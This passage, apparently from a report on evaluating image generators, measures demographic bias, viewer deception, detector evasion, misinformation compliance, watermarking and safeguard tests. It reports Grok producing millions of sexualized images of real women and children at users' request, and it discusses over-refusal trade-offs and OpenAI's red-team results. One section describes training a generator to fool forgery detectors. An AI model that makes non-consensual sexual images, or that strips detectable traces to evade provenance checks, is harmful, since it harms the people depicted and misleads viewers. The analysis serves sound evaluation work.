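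### Fine-tuning a video generator

The most complete evidence on how fine-tuning changes the people depicted comes from video. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced bias from the preference data to the scores and then to a video generator trained on those scores.

When one image in a pair showed a man and the other showed a woman doing the same thing, HPDv2 raters preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities, and Pick-a-Pic users preferred the woman for 11 of 18. Neither count is strong evidence of a gender preference, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

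The scores differed more clearly. Cai and colleagues generated images of men and women of seven ethnic groups doing 42 things, then scored them with prompts that said only "person". They also trained the video generator on each score and used three judge models to label the people in the new videos. The table gives the score gap in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean higher scores for men. The shares of men are derived from the study's measure of gender balance.

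| Score used in training | Score gap, men minus women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

HPSv2.0 worsened the imbalance between the numbers of men and women, while PickScore and HPSv2.1 reduced it considerably. The score that sexualized women most in the noise experiment was one of the two that reduced the imbalance, so a developer who checked only the numbers would miss the sexualization. The two versions of HPSv2 had opposite effects, so an audit should state exactly which version it tested.

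The gap in the score predicted the direction of the change but not its size. A gap of only 0.10 in favor of women accompanied a 29-point drop in the share of men. Other parts of the training also matter. T2V-Turbo, a finished video generator trained on HPSv2.1 together with two video models, showed a higher share of men than the generator it was built from, 92% compared with 88%. Testing a score can rule out a bad choice, but the trained generator still needs to be tested.

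The racial mix changed less. Cai and colleagues report that white people became less overrepresented after training on HPSv2.1, but this is a product of their measure, which subtracts an equal share from the actual share. The equal share seems to depend on how many groups appeared in the videos. It was 25% before training, when there were four groups, and 50% afterwards, when there were two. With these added back, the share of white people rose from 89% to 93%. It was 87% after training on HPSv2.0 and 88% after PickScore. Black and East Asian people, who together made up about 3% before training, no longer appeared after training on either version of HPSv2.

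The two audits also disagree about HPSv2. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it ranked white people highest, but Cai and colleagues found that both versions rated them slightly below the average for the seven groups. The studies used different images and prompts, and either could affect the ranking, so one audit is not enough to establish that a score favors a particular race.

Cai and colleagues also tried to correct the male bias with a deliberately biased score. They built 2.94 million pairs in which the image of a woman was always labeled as preferred, and trained a new score on them. Training the video generator on that score reduced the share of men from 90% to 65%. This method can offset an existing imbalance, but the developer has to measure the proportions during training and stop at the chosen target.

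### Preference pairs about hate

Another approach is to build preference data in which the better image is the less hateful one. Prasad and colleagues did this with DETONATE, a dataset covering race, gender and disability. They took about 25,000 hateful posts from existing collections, used them as prompts for Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and made ten images for each. Models and human annotators then picked out hateful and non-hateful images, which gave about 100,000 pairs.

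Training on these pairs reduced the toxicity of SDXL's images from 0.31 to 0.19 with a standard method, and to 0.12 with the best version of the researchers' own method. The test prompts came from the same dataset, which has about 25,000 prompts in total. The paper describes a held-out test set of the same size, so it is unclear how much the training and test prompts overlap.

DETONATE addresses a narrower problem than the biases in PickScore and HPSv2. Its posts came from searches for slurs and similar keywords, so it contains little of the polite or coded language that can also express contempt. Only two people checked the labels, which is few for judging what offends several groups. Because the prompts are hateful, the pairs provide no direct evidence about whom a generator should draw for "a doctor".

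The pairs could make that problem worse. If the hateful image shows a disabled person and the better one doesn't, a generator can learn to avoid hateful images by leaving disabled people out. Before training on such pairs, a developer should count how often each group appears in the chosen and rejected images.

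## Checking whether realistic images mislead viewers

Most people who ask for a photograph of a sunlit kitchen want it to look real, and that realism harms nobody. Realism is deceptive when it leads viewers to take a generated image for a record of something that happened. For this to happen, the image must look real, give viewers a false belief about the world, and reach them without a disclosure they notice and understand. A realistic dragon rarely fools anyone, but a realistic image of a flooded railway station can lead viewers to conclude that a station flooded, unless a label corrects them.

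### Realism as a merit in preference benchmarks

Preference benchmarks count realism only as a merit, because nobody asks their raters whether an image could mislead anyone. Preference scores also don't measure realism well. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RealGen* that a candid snapshot can look entirely real and still score low because it isn't attractive. They had GPT-5 compare generated images with real photographs and pick the more realistic one of each pair, so a win rate of 50% would mean the judge favored neither. Across the 13 existing generators they tested, the rank correlation between this win rate and the HPSv3 score works out to only 0.34. FLUX.1-dev had the highest HPSv3 score of the 13 but beat real photographs just 12.6% of the time. SRPO, a generator tuned for realism, had a lower HPSv3 score but won 40.7% of the time.

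### Hits, false alarms and bias

To measure whether people can recognize a generator's images, an evaluator shows them a mixture of real and generated images and asks which are which. A hit is a generated image that the viewer calls generated. A false alarm is a real photograph that the viewer calls generated. Accuracy combines the two and hides how suspicious the viewer is, so psychologists compute two separate numbers:

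sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the viewer can't tell the two kinds apart. A negative bias means the viewer leans towards calling images generated.

Suppose two groups each judge 100 generated images and 100 real ones:

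| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images called generated | 60 | 95 |
| Real photographs called generated | 40 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Bias | 0 | −1.16 |

Group B is somewhat better than group A at telling generated images from real ones, but it also dismisses three out of four real photographs, which might include evidence of a crime. On a test made up only of generated images, group B would score 95% and look expert. Training people to spot fakes could raise their scores in the same way, by making them more suspicious of every image, so an evaluator should measure how often they dismiss generated images and how often they dismiss real ones, before and after any training.

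### How well people do

In recent studies, people's accuracy at telling generated images from real ones ranges from close to chance to quite high. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 between August 2025 and January 2026. Each person judged 20 portraits from a pool of 70 real photographs, 70 images from GPT-4o and 70 from Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%, and the GPT-4o portraits were harder to recognize as generated than the Imagen ones.

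That accuracy should be compared with about 67%, not 50%, because two-thirds of the pool was generated and someone who called every portrait generated would get about 67%. Age also had a large effect, which the average doesn't show. On phones, accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 20 and 60. On computers, the difference over the same age range was about 9 points.

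In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found that 165 people told real photographs from AI-generated images with an average accuracy of only 54%. Pavão deliberately picked difficult cases, pairing real photographs from a web collection with carefully selected Midjourney images. The choice of images probably explains much of the gap between the two studies.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) provides hits and false alarms separately. Participants correctly identified 76% of generated images and 74% of real photographs across portraits, full-body pictures and group pictures. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35 and almost no bias toward either answer. But if only one image in ten were generated, as might be the case in a news feed, these viewers would correctly suspect 76 of every 1,000 images and wrongly suspect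 234, so only about a quarter of their suspicions would be right.

Accuracy on individual generated images in that study ranged from 32% to 99%. Someone who wants to deceive can make 20 images and post the most convincing one, so the risk is greater than it would appear from the average image. An evaluator should test a random sample to describe the generator's usual output, and a second sample with the most convincing of 20 images for each prompt to approximate what a deceiver would post.

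All three studies used pictures of people, in which viewers can look for waxy skin or malformed hands. Their results may not apply to images of a flooded street or a damaged car. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, cites a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance at telling real images, audio and text from synthetic ones.

### Measuring what viewers believe

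Another limitation of recognition tests is that participants know to expect fakes, while someone scrolling through the news may never ask whether a picture is real. People can also recognize an image as generated and still believe the event it shows happened, perhaps taking the image for an illustration of a true story.

For a more direct test, the evaluator randomly assigns people to read a false headline alone, with a generated image, or with the same image and a label, then asks all of them whether the reported event took place.

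effect of the image = share who believe the headline with the image − share who believe it alone

If 30% of viewers believe a false headline alone, 45% believe it with the image and 33% believe it with the labeled image, the image adds 15 percentage points and the label removes 12 of them. The test should include true headlines with real photographs, because a label or warning that lowers belief in false events may also lower belief in true ones.

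### Training a generator to fool a detector

Ye and colleagues trained a generator with a detector's failure as the reward. They started from FLUX.1-dev and used two detectors. Forensic-Chat looks for visible signs such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. OmniAID looks for traces that people can't see, such as abnormal noise patterns. For each image, the researchers combined three rewards after normalizing each one within the batch:

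total reward = probability of "real" from Forensic-Chat + (1 − probability of "fake" from OmniAID) + match with the prompt

They compared the result with versions trained on preference scores. Neither the Effort detector nor GPT-5 was part of any reward.

| Reward used in training | "Real" score from Effort | "Real" score from GPT-5 | Wins against real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 43.0 | 12.6% |
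| PickScore | 12.8 | 45.2 | 23.0% |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 19.1% |
| Detectors | 31.7 | 92.8 | 43.4% |

Training on preference scores made the images somewhat more convincing to GPT-5 in direct comparisons, and training against detectors made them much more convincing. When a language model also rewrote the prompts, the win rate rose to 50.2%. That model had learned to ask for flaws and to add phrases such as "shot on iPhone".

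The preference scores hardly changed. PickScore was 23.59 for FLUX.1-dev and 23.58 for the detector-trained version, and HPSv3 was 13.58 and 13.61, respectively. A developer who tracked only those scores would have missed a more than threefold increase in how often the images beat real photographs.

GPT-5 judged these comparisons, so people may find the images less convincing than it did. Some of the gain may also come from earlier training on real photographs, whose effect the comparison doesn't isolate. Still, the improvement on Effort suggests that the generator learned more than the weaknesses of the two detectors in its reward.

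Such training rewards any change that makes detectors more likely to classify an image as real. Some changes, such as removing greasy skin, help a user who wants a natural portrait. But removing invisible noise patterns doesn't visibly improve the portrait, and it destroys evidence that a newsroom or social media company could use to identify the image as AI-generated. A developer who wants only more natural portraits could reward the absence of visible flaws and leave out detectors of invisible traces.

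*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training on preference and prompt-match rewards tends to produce images with visible flaws that still score highly. It adds a small reward model that penalizes those flaws, which makes the images more realistic. A developer who uses this remedy should therefore also repeat the tests of whether the images mislead viewers.

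Researchers can use the same kind of training to improve detectors. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) adjusts a generator to minimize this penalty, together with a second one that keeps its images realistic:

penalty = −ln(1 − probability of "fake")

An image that the detector rates 90% likely to be fake gets a penalty of 2.30, and one it rates 10% likely gets 0.11. Training therefore moves the generator towards images the detector misses, which expose the detector's weaknesses. It also makes the generator better at evading that detector, so users should be careful about releasing the generator.

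### Asking for pictures of false claims

Another kind of test measures how readily a generator helps someone deceive. The tester asks the generator to illustrate false claims that have circulated online and counts how often it complies. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, has run several such tests.

Chomnalez and Rubinson's *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (December 2025) reported that Google's Nano Banana Pro illustrated all 30 false claims tested on the first attempt. The claims concerned health, politics, the Middle East and well-known brands, and some came from Russian influence operations. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator complied with 80% of requests to illustrate false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections.

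| Test | Generator | False claims illustrated |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Grok | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| August 2024 | Midjourney | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| August 2024 | DALL-E | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| December 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's new generator | 80% |

OpenAI's rate seems to have risen from 10% to 80%, but the prompts differed, and the later ones were all about candidates. The samples are also small, so a generator that refused one such prompt in ten would still illustrate all 30 claims about 4% of the time.

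Repeating the same test gives better evidence of a trend. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) did this in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute. In October they reran their spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company.

Other tests suggest that the format of the request and the person depicted matter too. In August 2026 the German fact-checkers at CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for images that imitated news outlets' social media posts about eight invented claims, including the German chancellor's resignation. According to PCWPlus' *Egyetlen AI chatboton kívül egyiknek sincs különösebb problémája az álhírgyártással*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot failed the test and Meta AI passed. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026)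 reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders. The Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review describes the companies' restrictions as a patchwork.

Compliance rates measure what a generator will make, not how many people its images mislead. NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false midterm claims across 12 platforms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), but some of those claims may not have involved AI. To connect compliance with how often viewers are misled, an evaluator can use the images from a compliance test in the headline experiment.

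### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

A provenance mark is metadata or an invisible watermark that records that an image was generated. Under C2PA, the main standard for metadata, the provider's software attaches a statement about the image's origin and a digital fingerprint of the image to the file, and signs both with a secret key. Other software can then check the signature and detect whether anyone has changed the statement or the image. Because the statement is stored separately from the pixels, a screenshot doesn't copy it, and a website that strips metadata from uploads removes it.

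SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark that a matching detector can find. It is stored in the pixels rather than the metadata, so a screenshot can preserve it. Cropping, heavy compression or redrawing the picture with another generator may weaken it. An evaluator can measure this by applying each change to a few hundred marked images and recording how often the detector still finds the mark. The test also needs unmarked photographs to measure false alarms.

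In April 2026, OpenAI warned that the "heightened realism" of ChatGPT Images 2.0 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events. It marked the images with C2PA metadata and an invisible watermark, and used an internal tool to check for the watermark. In September, OpenAI repeated the warning for ChatGPT Images 2.5 and announced that it was adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. The system cards for both versions describe filters and these marks, but neither reports a test of whether viewers mistake the images for photographs.

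A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real, because someone may have removed the mark or used a generator that never adds one. A picture of a real event may also carry a mark, for example if someone used a generator to brighten a genuine photograph of a flood.

Marks also help viewers only if someone checks them. Nano Banana Pro adds a visible mark in a corner as well as SynthID, but Chomnalez and Rubinson found the visible one easy to crop out. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. California's AI Transparency Act requires digital labels in generated images, but most chatbots don't look for them, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New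 Law* (Ahmed, 2026).

The losses at each step of disclosure multiply. Suppose a provider marks 95% of its images, 60% of the marks survive until someone posts the image, platforms check and display half of those, and 70% of viewers notice the label. Then 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.20, so viewers notice a label in only one viewing in five. Marking every image would raise this only to 21%, while displaying every surviving mark would double it to 40%.

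### The EU's disclosure rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. The EU delayed this duty for some systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Cobalt, the package entered into force on 27 July 2026.

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026. That extension has expired, so the duty now covers both old and new generators. Providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August, though Cobalt notes that the European Commission recommends it where technically feasible. The Commission has also published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on marking.

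Article 50(4) separately requires a deployer who makes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, as ComplianceHub explains. Under the Act, a deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The duty therefore covers a company that publishes a fake photograph of a rival's factory, but it may not cover someone who posts one as a private joke.

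An evaluator can check compliance with Article 50(2) by downloading images and looking for the machine-readable mark. This doesn't establish whether the disclosure is effective, because viewers can't see the mark until software displays it.

### Whether the poster is to blame

Many people would say that whoever posts an image is to blame if it deceives, and this seems largely right when the prompt looks innocent. The same picture of a flooded station can illustrate a novel or start a panic, and the generator has no information about which use is intended. People don't usually blame a camera maker for a staged photograph. The most one can ask of the provider in such cases is a durable watermark.

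But a generator can also make a user's false claim more convincing. In three of NewsGuard's 30 tests, Nano Banana Pro added credible details that the prompt hadn't requested. When asked for an MSNBC broadcast about a supposed threat to two commentators, it depicted a real presenter, Nicolle Wallace. When asked for a post by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it added her name and an invented account handle.

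Other prompts are obviously risky before anyone posts the image, such as a request for a picture of a named minister announcing an invented medical finding. Providers can refuse these requests. Greene et al. (2025) report that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the major-party candidates in the month before the 2024 US election. Refusals also block satire and legitimate illustration, so a provider may prefer to generate an obvious cartoon or add a prominent label.

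Google's policy puts the duty on users, who may not facilitate misleading claims about government or harmful health practices "in order to deceive". A generator can't check a user's intentions, so an evaluator should record which false or identifying details in each image came from the prompt, which ones the generator added, and whether the file carries a working mark. The user is responsible for the details in the prompt, and the provider is responsible for the added details and the mark.

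## Checking for harmful images and needless refusals

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Prompts such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" were enough, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted the results publicly. These images would have scored well on a test of prompt fidelity because Grok did what users asked. A test for harm has to count both the images a generator should have refused to make and the allowed requests it refused.

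### Counting Grok's images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which drew a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), an OpenAI model scored how likely each image was to be sexualized, to be photorealistic and to show a minor. People then reviewed the images the model flagged as likely to show a child.

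The counts appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH classified 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualized, including 101 that appeared to show children, and scaled both counts up:

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million = 3.00 million sexualized images

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million = 23,300 sexualized images of children

The first estimate has little sampling uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The second depends on only 101 images, so its interval is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

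Classification errors could matter more. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless images and missed no sexualized ones, the true share would be (0.65 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 61%, which is 2.8 million images. For children, human reviewers removed false alarms but couldn't recover any children the model had missed. They also counted only people who clearly appeared to be under 18, so the estimate for children is more likely too low than too high.

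In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used one model to detect women in 525,000 of these images and another to classify whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

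*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that 53% of about 20,000 images showed people in "minimal attire". The nonprofit's follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that the share was much lower two weeks later.

| Count | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, first sample | 25 December – 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
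| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualized adults and children | 65% |
| New York Times | 1–7 January | Sexualized women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics, second sample | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |

The first three shares differ less than they seem to. In AI Forensics' first sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Taking 81% of the 53% gives 43%, which is close to the newspaper's figure.

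The figures for children also measure different things. AI Forensics found that 2% of all the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing, while CCDH's 0.5% counts only sexualized images of children.

### Why the images don't show consent

CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing" as a sexualized image, so an invented model in a swimsuit advertisement would count. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't examine the prompts, so its estimate of three million doesn't separate edits of real photographs from images that Grok made from text alone. The number of sexualized images that Grok made without someone's consent is therefore unknown.

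A better image classifier couldn't provide that number, because consent isn't visible in an image. But on X, much of the missing evidence was public. An auditor could check whether a request included a photograph of a real person and whether that person had made the request. Some of the people depicted also objected publicly. On 5 January, one woman told Grok to delete its image of her and wrote that she had never given permission.

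Suppose an auditor checks 500 of the 3 million sexualized images and finds that 400 are edits of real people's photographs, 380 of them requested by someone other than the person pictured. Those 380 are 76% of the sample, which would suggest about 2.3 million such edits in total. This would only approximate the number made without permission, since a friend may have had permission and a stranger may have posed as the person in the photograph.

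A sexualized image of a child is abusive regardless of consent or who asked for it. Outside evaluators can't test for such images by requesting them, since making them is a crime in many countries even for research. CCDH studied images that were already public and reported those of children to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material.

### Restrictions on Grok

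Around 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. Six days later, it announced that nobody could ask Grok's X account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Because the rule applies to everyone, X doesn't need to know whether the person pictured consented. The rule also blocks people who want to edit their own holiday photographs, but that seems a minor drawback compared with the abuse it prevents.

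The second AI Forensics sample suggests that the restrictions on X worked to some extent. Requiring payment would by itself reduce the number of images but not necessarily the share that were sexualized, so the fall in that share from about half to below 10% suggests that X also changed what Grok would make. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes, so counting only bikinis would have overestimated the improvement.

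The restrictions also applied only to X. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images, including full nudity. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found that the Grok platform still hosted explicit images. A provider's safeguards can differ between products that use the same generator, so an evaluator should test each product.

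Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children that CCDH had found in its sample were still accessible on X.

### Investigations and the law

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and several countries banned Grok. A bipartisan group of 35 US attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to prevent such images. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over explicit images of her, and the company sued her back, arguing that the dispute belonged in Texas.

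Neither of the two main European investigations had produced a ruling by its latest public update. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

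The European Commission opened its investigation in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In early December, Vergnolle (2026) still considered the outcome open in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

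These cases depend on whom the law holds responsible. Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who makes illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it, but the British and European investigations concern the platform's duties. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law limits what it can do about chatbots that aren't part of a social network.

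An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more rules or should first enforce those it has. Enforcing the Digital Services Act could make X assess Grok properly. But that law is hard to apply to a small website that only undresses people in photographs, so banning the tools adds some protection. In the UK, Ofcom (2026) warned in September that within weeks platforms would need safeguards against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

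### How a provider tests its safeguards

Outsiders saw Grok's failures because the images were public. For most services, the main evidence is what the provider publishes about its own tests. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes two layers of protection. The prompt layer checks the request before generation begins. The image layer, a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, checks the inputs and the finished image.

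To test these layers, OpenAI wrote adversarial prompts, which are designed to produce forbidden images. It generated images from them, had a judge model grade each image ten times, and used the consensus as the verdict. It then counted how many of the forbidden images each layer would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons about the request before drawing.

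| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of those, caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of those, caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of those, undetected | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Someone who looked only at detection would conclude that the standard mode is safer, since its filters miss 3.9% of forbidden images and those of the thinking mode miss 12.5%. But users are exposed to an image only if the generator makes it and both layers miss it:

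share that gets through = share that breaks policy × share of those undetected

Standard mode: 685/3,112 × 27/685 = 27/3,112 = 0.87%

Thinking mode: 464/6,944 × 58/464 = 58/6,944 = 0.84%

The two modes are practically equal. OpenAI says it trained the thinking mode to turn a forbidden request into a safe image, so fewer forbidden images reach the filters. Those that do are probably harder to detect, because the mode has already dealt with the more obvious requests. Improving the generator can therefore lower the filters' detection rate.

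The table also shows that, in standard mode, each layer catches most of the forbidden images that the other misses. The image layer alone misses 12.7% of forbidden images, and the prompt layer alone misses 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, 2.9% of the images, or about 20, would get past both layers. The actual number was 27, so the mistakes are slightly related.

The overlap could be larger than measured, because any harmful image that the judge model labels harmless counts as safe, whether or not a filter would have stopped it. If the judge and the image layer make similar mistakes, which seems likely when both are reasoning models applying the same policy, the real share that gets through is higher than the measured share. People could grade a random sample of the "safe" images to estimate the difference.

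The 0.87% figure is also a poor guide to everyday use, as OpenAI stresses, because ordinary users rarely write such prompts. But even a very low rate would matter at OpenAI's scale. It reports 4 billion images a week, so one undetected forbidden image in a million would mean 4,000 a week.

Some harmful images look innocent to anyone without the right training. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and in a few cases found the content accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI then built a monitor for this risk and tested it on 772 images. The card says the monitor's accuracy is comparable to that of OpenAI's systems for text but gives no figures.

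### Results for Images 2.5

In September, OpenAI published a similar test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, which comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. The card divides the results by policy area. The first three numeric columns show how often an adversarial prompt led to a forbidden image that no filter stopped.

| Policy area | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare | Blocked, Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
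| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 21.9% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 89.1% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 11.9% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 16.3% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.4% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 22.3% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 9.2% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 25.4% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 10.2% |
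| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 23.9% |

Sunburst scores better than Images 2.0 in most rows, but none of the differences shown in the rate of unsafe images is statistically significant. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, so the improvement from 2.56% to zero could come from a single image.

The fourfold reduction for sexual content could easily be chance. The percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, on which Images 2.0 let through four forbidden images and Sunburst one. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which the two systems had different results. In the case most favorable to Sunburst, its one failure was on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed, leaving three prompts that only Images 2.0 failed. If the two systems were equally safe, all three differences would favor the same system one time in four.

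The card marks 12 other differences as significant, all in how often the system made a safe image or blocked the request. OpenAI didn't adjust for the 60 comparisons in the tables, so about three would appear significant even if nothing had changed.

Images 2.0 lets through 1.64% of the prompts in this card but 0.87% in its own card. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have changed, so an evaluator can compare systems only within one card.

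The filters caught a larger share of sexual requests than of requests involving wrongdoing. For sexual prompts, Sunburst made a safe image only 10.4% of the time, so safety depends almost entirely on blocking. The filters stopped more than 99% of the sexual requests that didn't end in a safe image. For wrongdoing, they stopped only 78% of such requests, possibly because a forged document can look like any other document.

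OpenAI has since moved on to Images 2.6, so the figures for 2.5 may no longer describe the current service.

### Refusing what the rules allow

None of the results for Images 2.0 and 2.5 show how often the safeguards stop a harmless request. A system that blocked every request would get a perfect result on both tests. OpenAI did measure over-refusal in its 2025 addendum on GPT-4o image generation, comparing its filters alone with the same filters plus a chat model that could refuse a request before any image was made.

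| Test prompts | Safe, filters only | Safe, with chat refusals | Not over-refused, filters only | Not over-refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Generated automatically | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals raised the share of safe outputs by 1.6 percentage points and the over-refusal rate by 8.5 points. If each increase applied to 1,000 requests, chat refusals would prevent 16 forbidden images and turn away 85 legitimate requests, or about five for each image prevented.

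Whether preventing a harmful image justifies needless refusals depends on the harm. Five needless refusals are easily justified if they prevent one sexual image of a real person, who may never have used the generator. They are harder to justify if the forbidden image is a slightly too bloody battle scene. On prompts about violence, abuse and hate, chat refusals raised the safe share from 91.4% to 95.2%, but over-refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, the safe share rose from 97.1% to 97.9% and over-refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%. A provider can set a different balance for each policy area, and an evaluator should report the areas separately.

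The findings were very different for the realistic prompts, where chat refusals hardly affected either result and over-refusals stayed below 1%. The outside testers were looking for weaknesses, so their prompts were probably close to the limits of what the policy allows, where mistakes are most likely. The figure for realistic prompts better describes an ordinary user's experience, but a war illustrator or a sex educator would see results closer to the testers' figure.

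OpenAI deliberately accepted one kind of over-refusal. At launch, users could not edit photographs of real-looking children, so OpenAI used a classifier to detect children and set it to label doubtful cases as children. The classifier recognized 97% of the children in the test set, but only 80% of the images it labeled as showing children actually did.

In practice, the second figure could be much lower, because children made up more than half of the realistic people in the test set. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 uploaded portraits show children, and the classifier mistakes a fifth of the adults for children. It would flag 97 children and 180 adults, so about two-thirds of the people flagged would be adults who couldn't edit their own photographs. This may still be the right setting, but accuracy on a balanced test set wouldn't show that most of the people flagged would be adults.

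Whether a refusal counts as over-refusal also depends on the provider's rules. OpenAI chose to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. Under the definition used here, refusing such a request is correct even when the request is harmless. If users object, the remedy is to change the rule.

### Independent tests and altered requests

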